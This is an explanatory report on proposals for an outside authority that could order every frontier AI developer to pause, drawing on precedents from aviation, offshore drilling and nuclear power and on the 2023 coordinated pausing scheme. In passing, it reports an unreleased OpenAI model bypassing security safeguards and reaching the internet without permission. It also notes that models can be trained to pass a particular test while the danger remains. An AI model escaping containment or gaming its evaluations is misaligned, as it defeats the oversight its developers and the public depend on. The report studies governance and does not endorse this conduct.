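# Independent bodies empowered to declare when all frontier AI developers must pause

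## What it means to give one body the power to pause every developer

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to train a new model, when to use it internally and when to sell it. Several proposals would give part of that decision to one outside body, which could declare that all the leading companies must stop at the same time. A *pause authority* is a body outside the companies whose declaration obliges every covered developer to pause. It might be a government institute, a scientific panel, an independent evaluator or a regulatory agency.

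Calls for ways to slow AI development multiplied in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that companies and countries face competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in September that progress should slow enough for companies and governments to deal with the risks. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. But supporting a slower pace does not imply supporting a pause authority. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and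 asked for laws that would slow it.

### Who would pause, and what

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A law would have to define the term with numerical thresholds. According to BestHub, a technology site, Anthropic's policy framework would require outside tests of models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, if the company also has AI revenue above $500 million or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial thresholds would presumably exempt universities and small firms, but under a pause they would also let a company just below them continue while its larger rivals had to stop.

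An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who signed the July statement, pointed to two from her own work, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability beyond which developers may continue only with stated safeguards in place. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide thresholds in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Developers would commit not to cross them until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. He did not say where the first limit should lie, but one measure he suggested is perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Unlike a hacking test, perplexity tracks a model's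 general progress and does not directly measure any particular danger.

A *trigger* is a finding or event that starts a pause under an agreed rule. A model crossing a threshold before its safeguards are ready would be one trigger, and a serious accident might be another.

A *pause* is a temporary stop to a named activity, unlike the permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed in a bill (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The activity matters because people use "pause" for stops at three stages of a model's lifecycle.

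A pause on training keeps a new model from being created. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. The company is continuing smaller research runs during the pause, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

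A pause of internal use lets the company finish the model but keeps its staff from using it. Anthropic is trying a version in which it waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable successors. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei has raised the possibility of legislation with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

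A pause on release keeps the public from using a model that the company already has and may already use. The Observer columnist would pause only release, and he wants investment and research to continue at full speed. He compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which may experiment with dangerous compounds but may not send them to pharmacies before safety tests.

Which stage to pause depends on where the harm would come from. A criminal who wants a model's help in breaking into a bank needs access to the model, so a pause on release would hinder him. It would not have prevented the incident that led OpenAI to delay training in September, when, as Lotz reports, an unreleased internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A pause on training, however, would leave every existing model in use. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two Berkeley professors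 interviewed for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, accept that limitation. They and their co-authors want to stop training frontier models for perhaps ten years while people keep using existing ones.

### Four jobs

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. Four jobs are still unfinished at that point, and proposals often fail to distinguish them.

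1. *Gathering evidence.* Somebody has to run the tests, repeat them, and find out whether other companies' models can do the same.
2. *Judging it.* Somebody has to decide whether the result is bad enough to justify a stop. The test alone cannot settle this, because the answer also depends on how good the world's defences are and what a stop would cost.
3. *Ordering the pause.* Somebody has to tell named companies to stop a named activity, from a given date and until some condition holds.
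4. *Enforcing it.* Somebody has to check that the companies have stopped, and make it costly for them if they have not.

A body can be good at one of these and lack the authority or skill for the others. A testing laboratory may know more about a model than anyone in government and still have no mandate to weigh a company's losses against the public's safety. An agency with the power to fine companies may not be able to tell whether an alarming result reflects a dangerous model or a badly designed test.

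Existing plans separate the job of gathering evidence from the job of deciding. One framework would make developers submit each model to CAISI, the US government's testing centre, before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on that framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the decision would stay with the developer, because the centre could not block a release and the developer could go ahead anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The commentary adds that the requirement's force depends on how far the centre has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

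The White House Accord on Super Intelligence divides the work differently. President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists its four layers as controls on the model, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The auditor gathers evidence, while the board committee, which sits inside the company, judges it and gives the orders. Nobody enforces the Accord, because it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

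The Accord also sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This matters more for a pause authority than for ordinary auditing. Six auditors could test six companies in six ways, and even if each did a competent job, a body that wanted to declare that *every* developer must pause would still lack comparable results.

### Advisory findings, contracts and legal orders

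An *advisory finding* is a published judgement that obliges nobody to act, so a company that ignores it breaches no duty. It may still alarm investors and customers, and a minister who disregards it may find that hard to explain.

A *binding order* is a decision that a developer must obey or face a penalty. Developers can create this obligation by contract, agreeing in advance to stop when a named body announces a trigger and to accept a loss, such as a forfeited deposit, if they do not. A 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing includes a similar arrangement. Contracts are quick because they need no new statute, but they bind only the companies that sign. They also raise problems under competition law, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products closely resembles a cartel. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged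 coordination to "pace" AI development.

A binding order can also get its force from law. A legal order applies even to companies that would never have signed a voluntary agreement, and a company that stops because a statute requires it can defend itself much more easily against an antitrust suit. However, the order applies only within the government's jurisdiction.

These cases differ in small points of wording. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates security agreements with companies, examined the Accord's text in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The former official writes that a government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The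 Accord uses the firmer "will" only where the companies commit to regular meetings on standards.

The commitment may still have some indirect force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, could punish companies that break a public promise. That seems plausible for a company that announced an audit and never held one. But the agency could not enforce a pause this way, because none of the four layers contains a promise to pause.

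### Why an outside declaration might help

A small example shows when even developers who fear the same danger might need an outsider to tell them to stop, and when being told would not be enough.

Suppose there are only two frontier developers, and each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause or continue training. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 4, because the danger falls and neither loses ground. If both continue, each gets 2. A developer that pauses alone gets 0, because its rival takes its customers and staff. A developer that continues alone gets 3, because it gains the lead but still runs a risk it would prefer nobody ran.

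| Payoff to a developer | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 4 | 0 |
| It continues | 3 | 2 |

Once both have paused, neither wants to start again, because it would get 3 instead of 4. But if both are continuing, neither wants to pause alone, because it would get 0 instead of 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and each developer's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to the other pausing. Pausing is worth 4*p* on average and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pausing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If each developer puts the other's chance of pausing at one half, both will continue and get 2, although both would have preferred to pause together and get 4.

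A trusted announcement can lift *p* above two-thirds at both companies on the same day by creating common knowledge. Each company then knows that the trigger has occurred, knows that the other knows, and knows that the other knows that it knows. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying he thought it would help establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary.

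The developers could make such announcements themselves, but theirs would be less credible. A developer that secretly plans to continue still does better if its rival pauses (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), so it has a motive to announce a pause it does not intend. A body with no stake in the race has no such motive. In the assurance game, that is enough for the body to do its job without any power to punish.

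If the payoff for continuing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other numbers stay the same, continuing becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does, because 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. The payoff might be higher because the leader expects to capture the whole market, or thinks the danger is smaller than its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An announcement fails here even if everyone trusts the announcer, because a developer that is certain its rival will pause still gains 1 by continuing.

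A penalty can close that gap. If an inspector detects a breach with probability *q* and the fine is *F*, in the same units as the payoffs, then a developer that continues alone expects 5 − *qF*. Pausing together becomes stable when that is less than 4, so the expected penalty *qF* must exceed 1. The fine must therefore exceed 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 10 if the chance is 10%, which is one reason inspection matters as much as the size of the fine.

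Even then, the fine does not make the declaration redundant. Suppose both developers are fined if both defy the order. A developer that expects its rival to defy gets 2 − *qF* from continuing and 0 from pausing, so it will continue unless the expected penalty, *qF*, is above 2. At a 50% chance of detection, a fine between 2 and 4 only turns the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which each developer still needs a reason to believe that the other will stop.

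These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, and people disagree about which game the developers are in. The July signatories described pressure not to slow down alone, which is consistent with both games because a lone pauser gets 0 in each. Schulman said he would like to see AI companies begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. That makes most sense if the developers are in something like the assurance game. According to UA.News, Amodei thinks only law can secure widespread compliance, which fits the prisoner's dilemma better.

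The behaviour of Amodei's own company, Anthropic, fits neither game very well. Anthropic delayed its training run without waiting for anyone else, so it cannot have expected a lone pause of about six weeks to be ruinous. Amodei argues that responsible practices help a company recruit and that competitors then copy those practices, which would raise the lone pauser's payoff above 0. A lone pause may well do a company little harm if it is short and much more if it is long, in which case the game changes with the length of the pause.

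The payoff of 4 for pausing together shrinks if a third developer beyond the body's reach keeps going. For American companies, such developers are mainly Chinese, and Observer reports concern in China that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to keep the country from catching up.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

Several bodies can test frontier models and a few governments can hold back individual ones, but as of 3 December no body appears to have the power to make every frontier developer pause at once. The testing bodies include Britain's AI Security Institute and the US body CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The White House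 completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, regards the framework as a licensing system in all but name, though the government had yet to release its text in mid-October. Washington held models back twice in the summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market under the AI Act. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the Accord's signatories met on 3 December and agreed dates for hiring auditors and setting minimum internal standards, but it does not mention a power to halt anything. In Congress, Representative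 Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI safety, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The roundup also mentions a business group, the Leadership Now Project, which wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but not their training.

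## Halts that regulators have ordered: the 737 MAX, Gulf drilling and Japan's reactors

No body can yet halt every frontier AI developer, but governments have stopped whole fleets of machines in other industries after a few failed. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Japan's nuclear reactors shut down one by one after the 2011 Fukushima accident, although no one ordered the whole fleet to stop.

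### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020

Two nearly new 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

China's aviation regulator was the first to act, telling Chinese airlines on 11 March to stop flying the MAX 8. It noted that both crashed aircraft were newly delivered and had gone down soon after take-off. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, still said it had no data showing the jets were unsafe, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. Canada barred the MAX on 13 March, and the FAA grounded it a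 few hours later. According to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*, the European agency and at least 42 countries had acted before the United States. Boeing recommended a worldwide suspension but said it remained confident in the aircraft.

The FAA set out its evidence in the emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Investigators had found new information in the Ethiopian wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off. The FAA combined this with newly refined satellite tracking of the flight path and saw "some similarities" between the two crashes, which it said warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The agency did not claim to know why either aircraft had crashed, and it was still waiting for the contents of the Ethiopian flight recorders, as GeekWire's *Canada grounds Boeing 737 MAX jets*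 (2019) reported.

This was a low standard of proof, and China had acted on even less. The regulators disagreed mainly about what to do while the cause was unknown. China considered two similar crashes enough reason to ground the aircraft until somebody could explain them. The FAA wanted data connecting the crashes before it would act, and it let the aircraft fly for three days because it had none.

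The law let the FAA ground the 737 MAX within hours of deciding to. If the agency's head finds that there is an air safety emergency, the agency may issue an order that takes effect immediately. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order then has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Under the 737 MAX order, planes already in the air could finish their flights but could not take off again, though the FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage or testing.

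The fines in the order were small, at up to $13,333 a flight for an individual or a small business and $1,466 for a pilot. The serious threat to an airline was that the FAA could revoke its operating certificate, which would ground all its other aircraft too. Obeying was also fairly cheap for the airlines because the MAX was a small part of their fleets. GeekWire counted 34 at Southwest, 24 at American and 14 at United.

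The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Investigators traced both crashes largely to MCAS, a flight-control program that could push the nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing employees had done part of the original certification work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing rewrote the program so that it compares two sensors and cannot keep overriding the pilots. When the FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, it replaced the prohibition with an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to the owners of a type of aircraft, which required corrective work on each existing MAX before it flew again. Airlines also had to complete new pilot training and maintenance, as the FAA explained in its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*.

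Boeing bore most of the cost of the 737 MAX grounding. In January 2020, almost ten months before the US grounding ended, it estimated the total at $18.6 billion, including compensation to airlines and the expense of disrupted production.

Nobody had the authority to ground the MAX worldwide. Air Transport World's *FAA grounds MAXs, cites new data and physical evidence* describes three days of "cascading groundings", in which each regulator controlled its own airlines and airspace and could see what the others had done. In the assurance game described earlier, a player hesitates because it would lose a lot by stopping alone. A regulator that grounded the MAX alone lost very little, and each new grounding made it harder for the remaining regulators to justify waiting. The return to service was much less orderly. Europe cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the United States,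 and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. National regulators without a common authority can therefore stop at nearly the same time and still restart years apart. That did little harm in aviation, but an AI developer allowed to resume training two years before its rivals would gain a large advantage.

### Deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, 2010

The drilling moratorium is the closer precedent for a pause authority because the government stopped many companies after one company's accident. The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling a well for BP when it exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted until July. President Obama asked Interior Secretary Ken Salazar to report within 30 days on what new precautions offshore drilling needed.

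Salazar published his report on 27 May and directed a six-month moratorium the next day. On 30 May the Minerals Management Service, the department's offshore regulator, told companies that the moratorium covered new wells in more than 500 feet of water. It halted work on 33 rigs in the Gulf, according to the national spill commission's account in IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. Production from existing wells continued. The department acted under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act and its regulations, which allow it to suspend an activity that threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment.

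#### Why the court blocked it

Companies that supplied boats and shipyards to the drillers, led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, sued in federal court in Louisiana on 7 June. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium 15 days later. He asked whether the companies would probably succeed in showing that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious" (*Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, Feldman, 2010). A US court applying that standard checks whether the agency looked at the relevant facts and gave a reason that connects them to its decision, but may not replace the agency's judgement with its own.

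Feldman could not find a connection between the report's findings and the scope of the moratorium. The report treated depths beyond 1,000 feet as especially difficult, but the moratorium began at 500 feet, and nobody had explained the change. The report examined Deepwater Horizon and BP without analysing the danger from the 33 other rigs, most of which had passed an inspection after the explosion. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. He also saw no sign that Salazar had considered a narrower measure, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules.

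David Guest, a lawyer at Earthjustice, defended the drilling moratorium by comparing it to grounding aircraft. If a 747 crashed, he said in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause, and he could not see why drilling was any different. The FAA's order grounding the MAX nine years later suggests a difference. The FAA noted that the two models it was grounding had nearly identical design features, so a defect in one aircraft was probably a defect in all of them. Drilling rigs have different equipment, crews and wells, so a regulator that wants to stop all of them has to identify a danger they share. The Interior Department had not done so in May 2010.

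#### The July suspension

On 12 July, Salazar replaced the suspension with a new one, set to end on 30 November. *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (Salazar, 2010) based the halt on equipment instead of water depth. It covered wells drilled with blowout preventers (large valve assemblies meant to seal a well that is out of control) on the seabed or on floating rigs.

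This time Salazar gave reasons for stopping everyone. Only a few manufacturers made the blowout preventers that drilling contractors used, and tests on those for BP's relief wells had revealed unexpected problems, so the failure might not be unique to Deepwater Horizon. His other two arguments would have held even if every other rig was as safe as its owner believed. First, after more than 80 days BP still could not stop the leak, and industry executives had admitted to Congress that they were unprepared to stop such blowouts. Second, the spill was using up the ships and equipment that any second spill would need. In March BP had claimed it could skim 491,721 barrels of oil a day from the sea, but by 5 July its skimmers had averaged less than 900.

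Salazar also listed the alternatives he had rejected, including one that would have let companies resume drilling early if they met set criteria. He turned it down because too many questions about safety and containment were still open for anyone to write the criteria. Instead he set an end date and told his regulator to hold public meetings and report to him by 31 October. He argued that the statute did not require him to weigh economic losses against the danger, and that another spill would cost more than the suspension anyway.

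It is debatable how much the new suspensions differed from the May moratorium. The Interior Department's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* stressed that they were based on drilling equipment rather than water depth. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal in September without deciding whether the May moratorium had been lawful, because Salazar had already withdrawn it. Judge James Dennis dissented because he thought the court should have ruled on the May moratorium, and he called the two "almost identical". Feldman later held the department in contempt for defying his injunction and awarded Hornbeck $530,000 in fees and costs, Courthouse News reported. The appeals court overturned the contempt finding by two votes to one in April 2013, according to Winston & Strawn's *Hornbeck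 Offshore Services Decision* (2013).

For almost three weeks between the injunction and the July suspension, companies were legally free to drill, but they do not seem to have done so. On 8 July the appeals court refused to put the injunction on hold because it saw no indication that drilling was likely to resume. The government had promised to stop drilling again, which probably deterred companies from sending rigs back to work. An AI developer might likewise hesitate to begin a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars if it expected a government to interrupt it.

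#### The experts who had not endorsed the halt

The executive summary of the May report recommended the moratorium and then stated that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed "the recommendations contained in this report". The experts had reviewed the report's 22 safety recommendations, but not the moratorium. Five of them, and three other experts the department had consulted, publicly disagreed with a blanket six-month halt.

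In *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), the Interior Department's inspector general traced the wording to a late-night edit. Salazar's counsellor Steve Black sent a draft to the White House at 11:38 p.m. on 26 May. The draft had the moratorium on the first page and the sentence about peer review on the second, directly below the safety recommendations it described. At 2:13 a.m. a member of the White House energy adviser's staff sent back a version with that sentence immediately after the moratorium. The department published the summary in that order later the same day.

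In her covering memorandum, *Report of Investigation*, the acting inspector general concluded that the edit had created the false impression, but she did not find that anyone had intended it (Kendall, 2010). Every official interviewed denied any such intent, and Salazar had apologised to the experts by letter, by telephone and in person. Two of the experts told investigators they accepted it as a mistake, and a third was inclined to, though he said he could not really know. Doc Hastings, who chaired the House committee that had asked for the inquiry, was less forgiving. At a hearing two years later, he described a summary "edited to appear as though" engineering experts supported the moratorium (U.S. House of Representatives).

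Accounts also differ on how much the experts had seen. Feldman wrote that their draft had recommended a six-month moratorium on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. Black recalled some discussion of what a moratorium might cover, while one expert said nobody had raised the proposed moratorium with them.

The experts had helped gather evidence, and the president and his secretary had made the judgement. That division of work was defensible, but one sentence made the politicians' judgement look like the experts' own. The sentence also helped to lose the case, since Feldman wrote that it might cause "some apprehension" about the process behind the report. One expert made the more basic complaint that the department had sought outside review for its 22 safety recommendations but not for a decision with far larger consequences.

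#### How it ended and what it cost

Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. By then BP had killed the well, many of the clean-up ships were available again, and the Interior Department had issued new rules on well design, blowout preventers and workplace safety. The department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) attached two conditions to new deepwater wells. Each company had to show it had enforceable commitments for the prompt supply of equipment to contain a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it complied with all the regulations. Salazar ended the halt because he judged the danger sufficiently reduced, though he conceded that government and industry still had work to do on containment.

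Drilling did not resume as soon as the formal halt ended. The national commission reported that some companies called the new rules a "de facto moratorium". On 28 February 2011, the renamed regulator, BOEMRE (2011), approved the first deepwater drilling permit since the explosion. The formal halt had lasted four and a half months, including the weeks of the injunction, and the first permit took another four and a half months.

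Predictions of the economic damage from the Gulf drilling moratorium were mostly too high. An early Interior Department analysis suggested that the Gulf Coast could temporarily lose 23,000 jobs. The American Petroleum Institute's *New Study* (2010) publicised an estimate of 19,536 by Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University. The federal inter-agency report *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) put temporary job losses at 8,000 to 12,000 and the fall in drilling companies' spending at $1.8 billion. A main reason for the lower job figure was that many companies had kept crews that earlier studies assumed they would dismiss. By mid-September only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment insurance because of the moratorium, although that number excludes self-employed workers, who could not claim.

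In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, Aldy later found that employment and wages had risen in Louisiana's oil-producing parishes. But he measured the combined effect of the spill, the moratorium and the huge clean-up effort, so the clean-up may have hidden losses from the moratorium. Louisiana's politicians did have a fair complaint about timing, because the government did not estimate the moratorium's cost until nearly four months after ordering it.

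### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Japan had 54 commercial reactors on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three of its reactors melted down. Fourteen months later no reactor in the country was running.

The government intervened most directly at the Hamaoka plant. On 6 May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the utility Chubu Electric to shut the plant because government seismologists put the chance of a magnitude-8 earthquake in the area within 30 years at 87%. Kan acknowledged that he had no legal power to order the closure, but the company's board agreed three days later, and the plant's last running reactor stopped on 14 May.

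Routine inspections stopped most of the others. Japanese law required each reactor to shut down for inspection about every 13 months. Before the accident, reactors normally restarted after a few months, but now they stayed shut. In July 2011 the government made restarts conditional on stress tests, analyses of how large an earthquake or tsunami a plant could survive before its fuel was damaged. Utilities also waited for the consent of the local governor and the host town. No statute gave these local leaders a veto, but custom and the utilities' safety agreements with them made it very hard to restart without their consent. The last reactor, Tomari 3 on the northern island of Hokkaido, shut down on 5 May 2012, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time since 1970.

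The government feared electricity shortages that summer and approved the restart of two reactors at Ohi in July. Both shut down again for inspection in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

By that time Japan had a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which began work in September 2012. Parliament had replaced the old regulator because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The prime minister appoints the new authority's five commissioners with parliament's consent. Its standards came into force on 8 July 2013 and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. They required plants to withstand stronger earthquakes and higher tsunamis, have more backup power and prepare for a meltdown.

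The authority examined the reactors one at a time. Kyushu Electric applied for Sendai 1, in the country's south-west, on the day the standards took effect. The authority approved the plant's basic safety design in September 2014, the city and the governor consented that autumn, and the reactor restarted in August 2015. In March 2016 a district court made Kansai Electric shut down Takahama 3, even though the reactor had passed the authority's review and restarted weeks before. A higher court lifted the order a year later. In November 2024 the authority rejected a reactor for the first time, Tsuruga 2, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Fourteen reactors had restarted by the end of that year.

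Japan replaced the lost electricity largely by burning imported gas, oil and coal. The industry ministry estimated that the extra fuel cost about 3.6 trillion yen in the 2013 financial year.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI training

All three halts followed disasters. AI has produced alarming incidents, such as the OpenAI model's escape to the internet in September, but nothing resembling two airliner crashes or a meltdown. Most supporters of a pause authority sensibly want it to act before such a disaster, but it would then lack the political support that disasters created for the other halts. The Gulf case suggests that even a disaster may not be enough, because a court can still question whether one company's failure shows that the others are unsafe.

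An AI authority might answer that because the companies use similar training methods, a dangerous behaviour in one company's model could well appear in another's. That is plausible, but somebody would have to test the other models to find out. Salazar's argument about scarce clean-up ships may apply better to AI. Suppose a new model finds flaws in software faster than defenders can repair them. While the defenders are busy, a second such model would do more harm than usual, even if it was no more dangerous than the first. The authority could then ask every company to wait without showing that each company's model was defective. But this would mainly justify a pause on release, since a model still in training does not add to the defenders' work unless it escapes or somebody steals it.

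Governments mostly lack the legal power to order a similar halt in AI. The FAA and the Interior Department could each act under a statute that already covered the emergency. The US government and the European Commission can hold back individual AI models, but neither appears able to stop training at every frontier developer. Japan's prime minister relied on a request rather than a legal order at Hamaoka, but Chubu Electric, a domestic utility in a heavily regulated industry, would have found it very hard to refuse eight weeks after a meltdown. Competing AI companies in different countries could decline such a request much more easily.

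Governments have some technical staff for AI, but not many. The US government's testing centre, for example, has a small budget and no permanent head. The older regulators had many more specialists but were not always trusted. Feldman noted suspicions that the Minerals Management Service was corrupt or incompetent, and Japan abolished its nuclear regulator. A government that hurriedly set up an AI authority after an accident would lack both specialists and trust.

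How easily outsiders could detect a breach depends on which activity the pause covers. Anyone with a receiver can follow an airliner's position, 33 drilling rigs are hard to hide, and a running reactor sends power to the grid. Releasing an AI model to the public is just as visible. But satellite images and electricity use reveal only that a large data centre is operating, not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company's internal use of a finished model leaves almost no trace outside the company. In the earlier example's terms, *q*, the probability of detecting a breach, is close to 1 for release and could be very low for internal use. A pause on training or internal use would therefore need inspectors with access to the companies' computing records.

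Aircraft, wells and reactors also needed official permission to operate even before the accidents. The FAA could threaten an airline's certificate. The Interior Department could withhold drilling permits, which kept drilling in the Gulf low for months after the suspension ended. In Japan, once a reactor had shut down for inspection, its owner needed approval to restart it. AI companies in the United States need no such permission to begin training. If they did, an authority could impose a pause by approving no new runs, without proving an emergency or interrupting a run already under way. Developers would then have to show that it was safe to continue, and the review might take as long as Sendai 1's, which kept a finished reactor idle for two years after its owner applied to restart it.

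## The 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing

AI companies could agree to let an outsider stop them before any law requires it. *Coordinated pausing*, which Alaga and Schuett wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, in September 2023, describes how such an agreement might work. At the time, companies had begun testing models for dangers, but nobody had settled what should happen when a model failed. ARC Evals, an evaluation group now known as METR, had tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and concluded that they lacked the dangerous capabilities it was looking for.

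Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking every developer to stop training for six months. No company paused. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Alaga and Schuett wanted a test result to start the pause, so that companies would stop together, and only when someone had found a particular danger.

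### The five steps

1. *Evaluation.* Somebody tests every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop a biological weapon.
2. *Individual pause.* If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models.
3. *Coordinated pause.* The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
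4. *Investigation.* The developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. An outside party should probably oversee this.
5. *Resumption.* Work restarts once the models meet a safety threshold.

The proposed pause is unusually broad. Developers would halt training and release, restrict customers' access to similar models already on sale, and withhold research that could help others build such models. A company cannot withdraw a model after making it freely available to download, so Alaga and Schuett add that participants should not release frontier models this way.

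The proposal also suggests stricter requirements for ending a pause than for avoiding one. A model might have to pass more demanding and more varied tests than the ones it failed. This seems wise, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass a particular test and leave the underlying danger in place.

### Four versions

The steps are the same in every version of the scheme, but the versions give different people control over them.

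| Version | Who sets off the joint pause | What binds a developer | What a defector faces | Who allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, for itself | Public pressure | Bad publicity | Each developer, for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model fails, by notifying the others | A contract among the developers | A contractual penalty | The developers together |
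| Mutual auditor | The auditor | A contract between each developer and the auditor | A claim for breach of contract | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator, after a failed evaluation | A statute or regulation | Fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

*Voluntary pausing* relies on companies to publish their test results before release, so that outside researchers can raise concerns. It needs no negotiation, and public expectations can change faster than a contract or a statute. But Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions. A company that runs its own tests can arrange to pass them, and a single company that ignores public pressure might cause severe harm.

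Under a *pausing agreement*, an outside organisation runs the tests, the developers watch one another and an arbitrator settles disputes. "Coordinated Pausing" expresses doubt that companies would sign. A company that signed could still pay the penalty instead of pausing, because in many countries it is hard to force a party to do what it promised. As an alternative, the paper suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership.

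A *legal requirement* is the only version that gives a democratic government a role in the decision. The authors thought countries should eventually adopt it, but expected this to take time. They also warned that developers might lobby for weak rules and that a government might discourage its regulator from enforcing them.

### One auditor for every developer

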